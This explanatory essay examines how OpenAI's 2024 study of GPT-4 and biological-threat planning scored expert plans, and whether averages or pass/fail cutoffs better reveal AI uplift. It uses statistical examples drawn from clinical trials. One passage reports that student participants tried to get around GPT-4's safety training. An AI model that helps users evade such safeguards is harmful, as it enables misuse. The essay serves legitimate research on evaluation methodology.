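# Turning expert plan scores into pass or fail, and what it does to reported AI uplift

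## What the OpenAI study scored and what it reported

An uplift study is an experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance at a task. Researchers usually assign volunteers at random to two groups, let both use the internet, and give only one the model. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results, or how much the model adds to what people can already do with a search engine. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers who had run or were running such experiments. The studies they discussed had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants. Biology was the most common field, and others included software engineering and medicine. Seven of the 16 studies dealt at least partly with the worst kinds of misuse by an attacker. AI developers and governments increasingly use such results when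 they decide how to release and regulate models.

The word "uplift" implies an improvement, but an experiment of this kind can show that a model helps, does nothing or does harm. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes this point in a survey of how different fields use the word. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer for the same reason, though it has remained in use.

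Researchers who study misuse cannot let participants carry out an attack to see whether it works, so most ask for something in writing, such as a plan, and have experts score it. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, distinguish this gain in knowledge or planning from a gain in hands-on skill, which only a laboratory test can measure. To interpret the scores, researchers can compare averages with and without AI, or they can choose a cutoff, the score at or above which a plan passes, and compare how many plans reach it. Statisticians call the second approach dichotomizing the score, because it turns a graded scale into two classes.

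The two methods can make the same data look very different. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a study on January 31, 2024 that used both, and readers still disagreed about what it had found.

### One hundred people and two versions of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment on GPT-4, then the company's main large language model (LLM). The company wanted a "tripwire", a test that would warn it when a model needed more caution and further testing. It believed the study was the largest yet of how AI affects people's access to dangerous biological information. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists only two earlier human studies in its table of studies in the field: a classroom exercise with about three groups,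 and a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, with 15 teams.

OpenAI recruited two cohorts, one of 50 experts and one of 50 students. The experts had PhDs and professional laboratory experience in biology. The students had taken at least one university course in biology, and were older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, with a median age of 25. Within each cohort, OpenAI randomly assigned 25 people to use the internet alone and 25 to use the internet plus GPT-4.

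The study divides the creation of a biological threat into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Every participant received the same five tasks, one for each stage, written by specialists at the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific. Participants worked through them in random order, so that practice on the early tasks would not favor any one stage. For security, each task concerned a different process and a different biological agent, so nobody could combine the answers into a working whole. Each participant therefore wrote five separate plans rather than one plan in five parts, and the graders scored each plan by itself.

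The supervised sessions lasted up to five hours, and most participants needed about three. Participants without GPT-4 could be disqualified for using any generative AI. Those with GPT-4 could use it as much or as little as they liked, and some never opened it while others used nothing else. The experiment therefore measures the effect of having GPT-4 available, which OpenAI acknowledged may be smaller than the effect of using it well.

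Experts in the AI group used a research-only version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had set up to answer dangerous biological questions directly, while students in the AI group used the standard version with its safety training intact. The students spent a fair amount of their time trying to get around that training. An automated text search flagged refusals in about 10 percent of the students' conversations and about 1 percent of the experts', though it also picked up a few technical errors. Around half the students used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts.

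Any larger gain for experts in the results therefore has at least two possible explanations. GPT-4 may help people more when they already know enough to ask good questions, or a model that answers everything may help more than one that refuses some requests. The data cannot separate the two, because only students had the standard version and only experts had the research version. Random assignment makes the comparison between people with and without the model fair within each cohort, but it does not make the comparison between cohorts fair, and OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from the latter.

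### What the graders scored

OpenAI recorded five outcomes for every task:

- Accuracy, from 1 to 10: whether the plan includes all the key steps, where 10 stands for successful completion of the task.
- Completeness, from 1 to 10: whether the plan includes the practical details that a person would need in order to carry out those steps.
- Innovation, from 1 to 10: whether the plan contains workable ideas that the grading guide did not anticipate.
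- Time taken.
- Difficulty, from 1 to 10, as the participants themselves rated it.

Experts scored the plans for accuracy, completeness and innovation. Gryphon Scientific wrote a detailed grading guide for each task, based on what an ideal answer would contain. An expert with a PhD in virology and over a decade of experience in threat assessment applied the guide, a second expert confirmed the scores, and an AI grader served as a third check. The human graders did not know which plans came from people with GPT-4, which is a strength of the study because a grader who expects AI to help may score those plans too high. However, few experts judged each plan. In a later study, Gupta and colleagues averaged four to six experts' ratings of every plan, which does more to reduce the influence of any one grader.

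Most of the later argument depends on the accuracy score, which was calculated in an unusual way. If a participant missed a basic step, the graders gave no credit for the more advanced steps that depended on it in that part of the guide, however well the participant had described them. OpenAI reasoned that failing the basic step would make success at the later ones impossible.

Suppose a section of the guide lists five steps in order. A participant who gets step 1 right, leaves out step 2, and describes steps 3, 4 and 5 perfectly earns credit for one step, the same as a participant who gets step 1 right and writes nothing more. Matthew Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that someone who makes an early mistake and gets everything else right scores much like someone who found nothing at all. Walsh describes the mistake as cancelling all the remaining steps of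 the plan, whereas OpenAI's own description limits the loss to the same section of the guide.

The rule also affects measured uplift, because the same amount of help can produce a large gain or none, depending on which steps it covers. If GPT-4 supplies the missing step 2 to the first participant, that person's credit rises from one step to five. If GPT-4 teaches the second participant steps 4 and 5 but not steps 2 and 3, that person's score does not change.

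A score like this is best treated as ordinal, meaning that its values have an order but the steps between them need not be equal. In a race, for example, the winner may beat the second-place runner by a tenth of a second while the third trails by a minute. An accuracy score of 8 is better than a 7, but the step from 7 to 8 need not represent as much added competence, or as much added danger, as the step from 2 to 3.

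Averaging accuracy scores assumes that every one-point step is worth the same. OpenAI's headline figures depend on this assumption. Researchers often make it, and it is not necessarily a mistake. *A Brief Introduction on Latent Variable Based Ordinal Regression Models*, a tutorial for people who analyze survey data, reports no broad consensus on how to evaluate ordinal data, since the right method often depends on the question.

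### The average gains

On average, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher on accuracy than experts with only the internet. For students the gain was 0.25 points. Completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. Accuracy rose on almost every task in both cohorts, and on magnification and formulation the students with GPT-4 reached the experts' baseline.

Access to the model had little effect on the other three outcomes. Innovation scores were low everywhere, perhaps because participants stuck to methods they knew to work. People with the model were no faster and did not find the tasks easier. OpenAI was also cautious about its completeness result. Language models produce long, detailed answers, while a person with a search engine may find a detail, judge it important and still not write it down. Some of the gain in completeness may therefore come from participants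 recording more detail in their answers.

The experts' accuracy gain of 0.88 points on a 1-to-10 scale is 9.8 percent of the scale's nine-point range. OpenAI wrote that it did not know what size of effect would be meaningful, and no agreed standard existed. Gupta and colleagues later called an uplift material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10 percent of a measure's range. The experts' gain falls just short of that size requirement. Gupta and colleagues chose the threshold for their own study and scales, so it is not a standard for OpenAI's study, but the comparison shows how close the result can be to a cutoff.

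The figures also describe a model from 2023, so they are weak evidence of what AI can do for people now. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices with a choice of newer models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. But *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) reports a hands-on laboratory trial of 153 novices in which AI access brought no significant gain on the main outcome.

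### What "not statistically significant" means

OpenAI reported that none of the differences it found was statistically significant. Much of the later dispute is about the phrase "statistically significant", which has a narrow technical meaning.

In a significance test, a researcher assumes that the model makes no difference, an assumption called the null hypothesis. The researcher then calculates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would occur if this and the test's other assumptions were true. That frequency is the p-value.

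Suppose three of six people, chosen at random, get the model. They score 6, 7 and 8, and the other three score 3, 4 and 5. If the model makes no difference, each person would have scored the same in either group, and the top three scorers ended up in the AI group by chance. There are 20 ways to choose three people out of six, and only one puts the top three scorers in the AI group, so the p-value is 1 in 20, or 0.05. Researchers commonly call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or less, and they call that limit the significance level.

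If two of the scores are swapped, the AI group has 5, 7 and 8 and the other group has 3, 4 and 6. The AI group is still more than two points ahead on average. But two of the 20 possible draws would now give it a lead at least that large, so the p-value is 0.10 and the result is no longer significant, although the evidence has barely changed.

The calculation of a p-value assumes that the model is useless, so a p-value of 0.10 does not mean that there is a 10 percent chance that it is. People often make this mistake, even with training. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants, including researchers, doctors and statistics teachers, and found such misreadings in every group.

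OpenAI's main test was a one-sided t-test, which compares two averages and checks only for a gain. The company then repeated the comparisons with the Mann-Whitney test, which uses only the rank order of the scores, and again found nothing significant. This partly addresses the worry about ordinal scores, because unequal steps between score values don't affect their rank order.

The six-person experiment also shows why a small study can miss a real effect. With three people in each group, the p-value can never be lower than 0.05, and it gets there only if every person with the model outscores every person without it. Even if a model helped most of its users a good deal, the experiment could still fail to reach that value nearly every time. An experiment this small has very little statistical power, which is the probability of finding a significant difference when a real one of a given size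 exists.

Groups of 25 do better, but they can still miss a real gain. Suppose that accuracy scores have a standard deviation of two points and that the model truly raises the average by one point. A single one-sided t-test on two groups of 25, at the 0.05 level, would detect that gain only a little more than half the time. Otherwise, the researchers would have to report "no significant difference" for a model that does help. OpenAI listed this among the study's limitations and wrote that 100 participants allowed it to detect only very large effects. It had kept the number down partly because of cost and time, and partly because every participant learns something about a dangerous subject.

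The phrase misleads most in small studies. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that even large effects may be "drowned in noise" when a study is small, so a lack of significance does not show that an effect is small. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting AI safety tests, recommends that developers state what an uplift experiment has the power to show and what it does not.

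There is one more complication, and it pulls the other way. A researcher who runs many tests will sooner or later get a significant result by luck. At the 0.05 level, a single test of a useless model raises a false alarm at most 5 percent of the time. Run 20 such tests, each independent of the others, and the chance of at least one false alarm climbs to about 64 percent. OpenAI tested each outcome, for each task, in each cohort. Five outcomes, five tasks and two cohorts make 50 comparisons, and in 50 independent tests of a useless model at least one false alarm would be more likely than not by a wide margin, at about 92 percent. (OpenAI's tests were not independent, since the same people did all five tasks, so the true figure would differ.)

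The usual remedy for running many tests is to require stronger evidence from each one. OpenAI used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, though critics soon disputed whether it was appropriate there. Any such correction reduces a study's power to detect real effects. In the six-person experiment, correcting for just two tests would require a p-value of 0.025 or less, which no set of scores from six people could produce.

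### From averages to a count

An average gain of 0.88 points does not show whether more people ended up with plans good enough to be dangerous, which somebody worried about misuse would want to know. OpenAI therefore took an accuracy score of 8 as a threshold for increased concern and counted how many people in each group reached it on each task. This amounts to comparing pass rates, the share of plans in each group that score at least 8, and it counts a plan that scored 7 the same as a plan that scored 1.

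OpenAI analyzed these counts separately for each task using Barnard's exact test, a method for comparing two proportions in small samples. More people reached the cutoff with GPT-4 than without it on almost all the tasks, but the differences were again not significant. The company also tried other cutoffs and reported those results in an appendix.

The study concluded that GPT-4 provides "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy, too small to be conclusive but enough to justify more research. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and professor emeritus at New York University, read the same publication and found "plenty of reason to be concerned". He accepted the study's method for the sake of argument and used OpenAI's own figures. He loosely described the 0.88-point gain as an average over five measures on a scale from 0 to 10, when it covers five tasks on a scale from 1 to 10, but that slip does not explain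 why he and OpenAI disagreed. He thought the experts' gain was sizeable and the correction for many tests was a mistake. He also considered using a cutoff poor practice in general, but still found the counts of high-scoring experts alarming.

No one had regraded a plan or recruited another participant. Why, then, could the same scores support both conclusions?

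## The case for counting plans that reach a cutoff

The two readings rest partly on different measures, the average score and the number of plans that reach the cutoff. Access to a model can change one of these a great deal and barely change the other.

OpenAI wrote in an appendix that only a 10 meant success in principle, but that it thought it reasonable to worry about scores close to 10 as well. The average could not show whether people with GPT-4 reached those scores more often, so the company counted the plans that met a cutoff. It compared the groups on each task and also added up each participant's passes across all five tasks.

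The case for a cutoff is that an attacker needs a plan that works, and ten plans that each leave out most of the key steps do not add up to one. If a model raises one person's score from 2 to 3 and another's from 8 to 9, an average counts the two improvements equally, even though the first plan is still useless and the second, which was nearly complete, is now closer to working.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) made a similar point about drug trials in its draft guidance *Patient-Focused Drug Development* (2023). If patients care most about their worst symptoms, there is very little reason for a trial to report their average symptoms over a week, even when the questionnaire is sound.

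A pass rate is also easier to use. An official told that a model raised accuracy by 0.88 points has to ask what a point means. "Four people in ten reached the level of concern with the model, and two in ten without it" needs less explaining. A commenter on *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026), a statistician's blog post against cutoffs, recalled raising the objection with a development economist. The economist agreed that the full measurements were more informative, but said that policymakers who don't understand them pay attention to effects on familiar cutoffs, such as the one for low birth weight.

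### Two ways for an average to mislead

Suppose thirty people each write one plan. Ten have only the internet, ten also have model A, and ten also have model B. Graders score the plans from 1 to 10, and a plan passes if it scores 8 or more.

| Group | Scores | Average | Plans that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 8, 8 | 4.4 | 2 of 10 |
| Model A | 5, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 6, 6, 8, 8 | 6.0 | 2 of 10 |
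| Model B | 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 8, 8, 8, 8 | 4.4 | 4 of 10 |

The average with model A is 1.6 points higher than with the internet alone, nearly twice the gain OpenAI found among experts. But the whole gain comes from poor plans that became mediocre. The pass rate is unchanged, so the risk ratio (the pass rate with the model divided by the pass rate without it) is exactly 1. Anyone who looked only at the average would worry about model A for the wrong reason, and perhaps needlessly.

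Model B doubles the number of plans that pass but leaves the average at 4.4, so anyone who looked only at the average would conclude that the model was harmless. When each group's plans are ranked from worst to best, the six weakest model B plans each score one point lower than their internet-only counterparts, the next two each score three points higher, and the top two score the same. The six points lost cancel the six gained. A model might have this effect if it helped people who checked its answers and misled people who copied them.

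(Ten people per group are far too few to rule out chance. The example takes the scores at face value in order to compare the summaries.)

Statisticians know the model B pattern well. *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect* (Snapinn and Jiang, 2007) illustrates it with two groups of patients that have the same average outcome but different spreads. More patients in the spread-out group passed the cutoff, and the treatment seemed to help some people and harm others. A commenter on Erik's post gave a similar example in which doubling the spread, with equal averages, put 40 percent of a group beyond the cutoff instead of 31 percent. The commenter thought such a result could be spurious, since the averages had not moved. Erik, who otherwise wants to discourage cutoffs, replied that this was partly a matter of opinion and depended on the context. In a study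 of misuse, researchers are looking for exactly these extra plans at the top of the scale.

### Responder analysis in medicine

Drug researchers have argued about this choice for decades under the name "responder analysis". They count patients as responders if they improve by a set amount or reach a set level, then compare the proportion of responders in each group. In one diet trial that Snapinn and Jiang cite, researchers compared how many people had lost at least 5 percent of their body weight after 12 weeks.

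A large clinical trial can find a statistically significant improvement that is too small for any patient to care about. Kieser, Röhmel and Friede (2004) note in *Power and sample size determination when assessing the clinical relevance* that regulators must therefore judge whether a benefit matters as well as whether it exists, and that several of their guidelines propose looking at the proportion of "responders", the patients who achieve a meaningful benefit. The European medicines agency, then called the EMEA, explained in *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002) that doctors find it hard to interpret a small improvement in an average score in diseases such as Alzheimer's and epilepsy, and that the number of responders describes the benefit to individual patients.

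*E9 Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (1998), an international guideline published by the FDA, also accepts the practice, with conditions. Categories are most useful when they have clear clinical relevance, and researchers should define them before the trial, because anyone who has seen the results may be tempted to pick a convenient cutoff. One example is counting patients whose condition rates "good" or better on an ordinal scale, which is very close to counting plans that score 8 or better.

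The statistician Stephen Senn, a persistent critic of responder analysis, accepts that some divisions are natural. After a course of antibiotics, it may make sense to ask only whether the infection is gone. But in *Disappointing dichotomies* (Senn, 2003) he argued that most cutoffs are arbitrary, and that "clinical relevance" had become "simply a mantra that is chanted to justify bad habits". In his example, doctors try to lower blood pressure because it predicts strokes, heart disease and kidney damage. Sorting patients into high and low does not bring a trial closer to measuring strokes, and the exact reading predicts strokes better than the category.

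This objection also applies to plan scores. An expert's score is at best a predictor of whether somebody could carry out an attack, which is the outcome that matters. It is still only a predictor after an 8 is relabeled as a pass.

Senn also warned that the word "responder" can lead readers to false conclusions about individuals. Even if every patient gained the same true benefit from a drug, measurement error alone would put some above the cutoff and others below it. Snapinn and Jiang add that if 30 percent of patients respond to a drug and 30 percent respond to a placebo, the drug probably caused none of the responses. A pass rate likewise has to be compared with the rate in the other group. Two people with model A wrote plans that passed, but so did two people without it, so those passes are not evidence of uplift.

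To guard against trivial gains, Kieser and Hauschke (2005), in *Assessment of the feasibility of alternative approaches*, proposed another method, which keeps the original scale and requires an average gain larger than a minimum that researchers set in advance. Gupta and colleagues used a similar rule in their uplift study, requiring a gain of 10 percent of the scale. Such a rule prevents alarm over tiny improvements, but it would still clear model B, which has no average gain.

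### What a pass would have to mean

Snapinn and Jiang make an exception to their criticism for cutoffs on which a real decision depends, such as a test value at which doctors send a patient to hospital or to surgery. Misuse researchers can make a similar and perhaps stronger argument, because the scores are meant to reflect a real division between attacks that work and attacks that fail. If plans scored 10 reliably succeeded and plans scored 9 reliably failed, researchers should simply count the 10s.

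OpenAI could not do that because, outside the ideation task, very few plans scored even 9, and cutoffs that high gave it no useful information. Its main count therefore includes plans that fall short of success by its own definition. A score of 8 does not show whether the person who wrote the plan would fill the gap with another hour of reading or never notice it. Even a 10 covers only a written answer to one of five tasks, and OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to create a biological threat.

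OpenAI also did not claim to know how much added access to information would be dangerous, and it expected the level to change as the technology for turning information into physical threats became easier to get. A cutoff that was right in January 2024 could be wrong a few years later even if the grading guide stayed the same. It could also be right for one task and wrong for another, because each of the five tasks had its own guide. Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments*, a paper on Alzheimer's disease, warns that one threshold for meaningful change is unlikely to suit every patient in every context.

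How much this matters depends on how the chance of success rises with the score. The table scales each of the three groups in the example up to a thousand people, keeping its mix of scores, and shows how many plans would work under three different assumptions about that rise.

| Chance that a plan works | Internet only | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps: 1 percent for every point | 44 | 60 | 44 |
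| Sharp line: zero below 8, 10 percent at 8 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Steep rise: zero up to 4, then 1 percent at 5, 2 percent at 6, 10 percent at 8 | 22 | 32 | 40 |

If a plan's chance of success rises by the same amount with each point, the average is the right summary, so model A is dangerous and the doubled pass rate with model B is a false alarm. If the chance depends only on whether the score reaches 8, the count is the right summary, so model B is dangerous and model A is not. We can't tell from the scores which assumption is true. That would take an experiment measuring how often plans with each score succeed, and no one in this field can run it.

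### An uncertain cutoff or the whole scale

Someone who favors cutoffs can reply that the average also rests on an assumption about danger. It assumes that every point adds the same amount, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's rule about missing basic steps. If one such gap makes a plan fail, most of the danger lies near the top of the scale, even if nobody can say exactly where it starts. If danger rises as steeply as it does in the table, a cutoff at 8 correctly identifies model B as the most dangerous, while the average puts model B level with the internet and far below model A. A cutoff in about the right place can be more informative than an average that bears no particular relation to success.

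This is a good argument against reporting only the average, but a weaker one for reporting only the count. Under the same steep rise, model A increases the number of working plans from 22 to 32, or about 45%, but the count of plans scoring at least 8 does not change.

Most critics of cutoffs want researchers to analyze the full scores and then report how many people did very well. A commenter on Erik's post compared this to choosing runners for the Olympics, where the coach makes a yes-or-no decision but still uses exact times. For drug trials, the EMEA recommended first testing whether the average has changed, and then using the number of responders to judge whether the change matters. The difference in responders need not be significant by itself, but it "cannot rescue otherwise disappointing results" on the main measure.

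A misuse study that followed that order strictly would miss model B, because the average has not changed and the analysis would stop before anyone looked at the four plans that passed. The rule makes sense for a company that wants to sell a drug and might search for a cutoff that makes it look good. But uplift is a possible harm, and the EMEA treated harms differently even in drug trials. It expected substantial differences in side effects to raise concern whatever the p-value.

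Snapinn and Jiang offer a version of the rejoinder that does detect model B's effect. They too would usually test the full scale first, but they also recommend comparing the whole distribution of outcomes and reporting the response rate at several cutoffs. In the example, 4 plans score at least 5 with the internet alone, compared with 10 with model A and 4 with model B. At 6 or more the counts are 2, 6 and 4, and at 8 or more they are 2, 2 and 4. These counts show that model A raises low scores and model B raises high ones, and a reader who distrusts one cutoff can look at another. Ordinal regression uses every cutoff in a single statistical model.

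Even an official who wants a single pass rate doesn't have to get it by simply counting passes, which loses some of a study's statistical power. *Improving the power of clinical trials of rheumatoid arthritis* describes an application of the "augmented binary method", which estimates the response rate from patients' full measurements. The result is still the proportion of patients who reach the target, but the estimate also uses how far above or below the target each patient finished.

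## The case against cutoffs and the information they discard

Under OpenAI's cutoff of 8, a score of 7 counts the same as a 1, and a 10 counts the same as an 8. Marcus objected that such thresholds "throw away information".

Statisticians have made the same complaint for decades. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002), in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*, picture four people on a bell curve, with B and C close together near the middle, A far to the left and D far to the right. Splitting the curve in the middle treats A and B as equals, and C and D as equals, but puts B and C in opposite classes even though they are nearly alike. A commenter on Erik's post gave the example of a blood test for pancreatitis that counts any level above 300 as positive. A level of 301 is almost no evidence of the disease and 3,000 is strong evidence, but both patients get the same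 label.

Cohen (1983) argued in *The Cost of Dichotomization* that splitting a rough measurement at a cutoff keeps its errors and adds new ones. He called it a misconception that a rough scale can support only pass and fail. Defenders of cutoffs sometimes suggest this, on the grounds that one grader's 7 is another's 8 and the lost detail was mostly noise. Suppose the pass mark is 8 and, in a group of 25 plans, a grader gives an 8 to one that deserved a 7. The mistake raises the average by 0.04 points on a ten-point scale, but it raises the pass rate by four percentage points, as much as if a hopeless plan had become a good one.

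### How much information a cutoff keeps

Cohen also calculated the size of the loss, and the same calculation works for an uplift study. Suppose each group has n people, scores are normally distributed, and access to a model raises everyone's score by the same small amount, δ, measured in standard deviations.

A researcher who compares two averages is looking for a gap of δ. Chance alone makes the observed gap vary by a typical amount, or standard error, of √(2/n).

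A researcher who compares pass rates measures a different gap. If the cutoff is z standard deviations above the internet-only average, a share p of that group passes. The model adds passes only by lifting people who were just below the cutoff over it. Their share is about δ × φ(z), where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at the cutoff. Each person's result is now 1 or 0, so the standard error of the gap is √(2p(1−p)/n).

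Dividing each gap by its standard error shows how far it stands out from chance. The gap in pass rates stands out less, by a factor of φ(z)/√(p(1−p)). Standard errors shrink only with the square root of the number of people, so the factor has to be squared to express the loss in people. The fraction of the information that survives is therefore

φ(z)² / (p(1−p)).

For example, if 10 percent of the internet-only group passes, the cutoff is 1.28 standard deviations above the average, and the curve there has a height of about 0.175. The square root of 0.1 × 0.9 is 0.3. Dividing 0.175 by 0.3 gives about 0.58, and squaring that gives 0.34.

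| Share that passes | Information kept | 25 people per group are worth about | People per group needed to match 25 with full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 64% | 16 | 39 |
| 20% | 49% | 12 | 51 |
| 10% | 34% | 9 | 73 |
| 4% | 19% | 5 | 129 |

Even the best possible cutoff, in the middle of the curve, loses as much information as dropping more than a third of the participants. The loss grows as the cutoff moves up, because fewer people score close enough to it for a small gain to carry them over. Misuse researchers have good reason to put their cutoffs near the top of the scale, but cutoffs there lose the most information. On OpenAI's formulation task, one of the 25 experts without GPT-4 (4 percent) reached a score of 8. If the scores were roughly normal, counting the people who reached 8 gave about as much information as full scores from five people in each group.

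Cohen found the same fraction for correlations between two graded measurements. (The formula as first printed lacks a square root, which a correction restored.) In one of Cohen's examples, a study of 80 people has a 78 percent chance of detecting a moderate correlation. Splitting the scores at the average lowers that chance to 57 percent, the same as in a study of 50 people with full scores. Splitting them one standard deviation from the average lowers it to 43 percent, the same as in a study of 35 people with full scores.

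MacCallum and colleagues found much the same in a simulated sample of 50. The correlation was significant on the full scores (p = 0.03) but not after the same data were split at the median (p = 0.15).

Erik van Zwet, Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell looked at 21,435 randomized medical trials, about two thirds of which had a yes-or-no outcome. Those trials recruited more people on average than trials with a numerical outcome, but they still had larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. The three researchers conclude that trial teams recruit extra people to make up for the poorer information in a yes-or-no outcome, but not enough of them. The comparison is rough because some outcomes, such as death, have no graded version.

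A researcher who wants categories can avoid most of the loss by using more than two. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) notes that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. Under the table's assumptions, four equal groups keep about 86 percent of the information and five keep about 90 percent.

Researchers who worry that the steps on an ordinal scale are unequal do not need a cutoff either. The rank-based Mann-Whitney test, which OpenAI also ran, does not assume equal steps, and Erik points out that it is about 95 percent as efficient as a t-test for normal data. By comparison, a cutoff that one person in ten passes loses 66 percent of the efficiency.

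### What the loss does to a study of fifty people

The study described earlier has 25 people in each group and a true gain of one point, which is half a standard deviation. A t-test on the full scores detects this gain about 54 percent of the time.

If the researchers instead count passes, with a cutoff that 10 percent of internet-only plans reach, the model raises the pass rate to about 22 percent. Anyone worried about misuse would want to know that the rate had more than doubled, but groups of 25 would have only between two and three passes without the model and between five and six with it. Barnard's test, which OpenAI used for its counts, detects a difference of this size only about 26 percent of the time. With a higher cutoff that only 4 percent of internet-only plans reach, the test detects the model's effect about 20 percent of the time.

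A t-test on the full scores would also have a power of about 26 percent with nine people per group, so counting passes in this example wastes the work of 32 of the 50 participants. *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that a well-powered uplift study needs a large sample and that the experiments are often long and costly. OpenAI paid its experts $100 an hour, according to Walsh. Recruiting three times as many people to make up for a cutoff also exposes three times as many to dangerous information, a risk that OpenAI had tried to limit.

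OpenAI's own results are consistent with this arithmetic. The company noted that the gain in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been its only test. When it instead added up each expert's passes across the five tasks, the gain was not significant at cutoffs of 7 or 8, although OpenAI described the effect sizes as "moderately large". Luck could produce the same pattern, so these results alone don't show that the cutoff hid a real gain.

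Discarding information makes it harder for a drug company to prove that its product works, so the company has a reason to stop. An AI developer running a misuse study lacks that reason, because discarding information makes it harder to show that its own product is dangerous. This doesn't mean that OpenAI chose a cutoff for that purpose. OpenAI published the average gains alongside the counts and warned that missing a real risk may be far worse than a false alarm. But a developer that reported only a non-significant pass rate would be presenting the least sensitive version of its own test.

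### Why an exact test does not recover the loss

An exact test was a good choice for OpenAI's counts. Common tests for comparing two proportions rely on approximations that work poorly when only a handful of people pass, while an exact test works through every result that could have occurred.

Mehta and Senchaudhuri (2003), in *Conditional versus Unconditional Exact Tests for Comparing Two Binomials*, explain the two main kinds of exact test with a small vaccine trial. Seven of 15 vaccinated people caught influenza, compared with 12 of 15 who received a placebo. If the vaccine does nothing, everyone had the same chance of infection. A researcher who knew that chance could add up the probabilities of all results at least as lopsided as the real one, but nobody knows it.

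Fisher's exact test avoids this problem by considering only the results with the same total number of infections as the real trial, which had 19. Among those results, the unknown chance cancels out. Because few such results are possible, the p-value can take only a few widely spaced values, and the test is usually stricter than the researcher intended. For the vaccine trial, it gives a p-value of 0.064.

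Barnard's test considers every possible result, whatever the total number of infections. It calculates the p-value for every possible chance of infection from 0 to 1 and reports the largest, so the reported p-value is not too low, whatever the true chance is. In the vaccine trial, the largest p-value is 0.034, which occurs at a chance of about 34 percent. With the usual limit of 0.05, the vaccine's effect is significant by Barnard's test but not by Fisher's.

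Mehta and Senchaudhuri found that Barnard's test is more powerful than Fisher's for tables with two groups and two outcomes, though its advantage shrinks in larger samples and reverses in larger tables. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, also report that tests of Barnard's type are generally more powerful than Fisher's in small and moderate samples. In the example with groups of 25 and a pass rate that rises from 10 to 22 percent, Fisher's test would detect the difference only about 20 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for Barnard's.

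Those six percentage points are a real gain, but they come from using the counts better. The test uses only the number of passes in each group, not the scores behind them. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts with GPT-4 passed and 1 of 25 without it. A one-sided Barnard's test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.12, and Fisher's gives about 0.17. Barnard's p-value would be the same whether the 21 experts with GPT-4 who failed had all scored 7 or all scored 1. "Exact" describes how the test calculates the probability of a false alarm, not how precisely it measures the model's effect.

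The counts would also have had to be very lopsided to reach significance. With one pass in the internet-only group, even five passes in the other group would narrowly miss the 0.05 level on Barnard's test. It takes six, and that is before any correction for the number of tests. (Marcus, who objected to that correction as well, drew attention to the fourfold difference.)

### When a cutoff detects more than an average

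All of these losses depend on the model shifting everyone's score by about the same amount. If it doesn't, the comparison can reverse.

Suppose that 10 percent of internet-only plans reach the cutoff of 8, and that GPT-4 helps only a fifth of participants, by supplying one last detail that raises their plans from 7 to 8. The pass rate goes from 10 to 30 percent, and Barnard's test with 25 people per group would detect that about half the time. But the average rises by only 0.2 points, and if the standard deviation is still about two points, a t-test would detect the gain only about one time in ten. Averaging dilutes the large effect on a few people because everyone else's scores stay the same.

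Changes in spread can have a similar effect, as with the model in the ten-plan example that helped some people and misled others. A commenter on Erik's post worked out an extreme case in which two groups have almost the same average but one has twice the spread. A study would need 443 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in pass rates, and about 39 million to have the same chance of detecting the difference in averages. Erik agreed that tests of the average have no power to detect a change in spread alone, and added that researchers can test for such a change directly.

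Cohen acknowledged from the start that one can construct data in which a split strengthens a relationship, for instance when the outcome jumps at a certain point. But he thought that such data were uncommon in the behavioral and social sciences, and that a model of the actual curve would handle them better than a split. MacCallum and colleagues agree on both points.

Plan scores may be one of the less common cases. Because of OpenAI's rule about missing basic steps, the same help from a model can add several points to one person's score and none to the next person's. If the gain comes from a few large jumps rather than a small, equal shift for everyone, the table of losses may overstate the loss from a cutoff, or even show a loss where there is a gain. Checking whether this happened would require the full scores, not just the pass counts.

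A researcher who runs both analyses and finds a stronger result with the cutoff may conclude that the model helps near the top of the scale, when the difference is due to chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated thousands of samples of 50 people from normally distributed data, for which a split must weaken the true correlation. When the true correlation was 0.3, the split still strengthened the observed correlation in 24 percent of the samples, and when it was 0.1, in 41 percent. (A gain of half a standard deviation between two equal groups corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24.) A stronger result after a split is therefore weak evidence that the split is justified in a study as small as OpenAI's.

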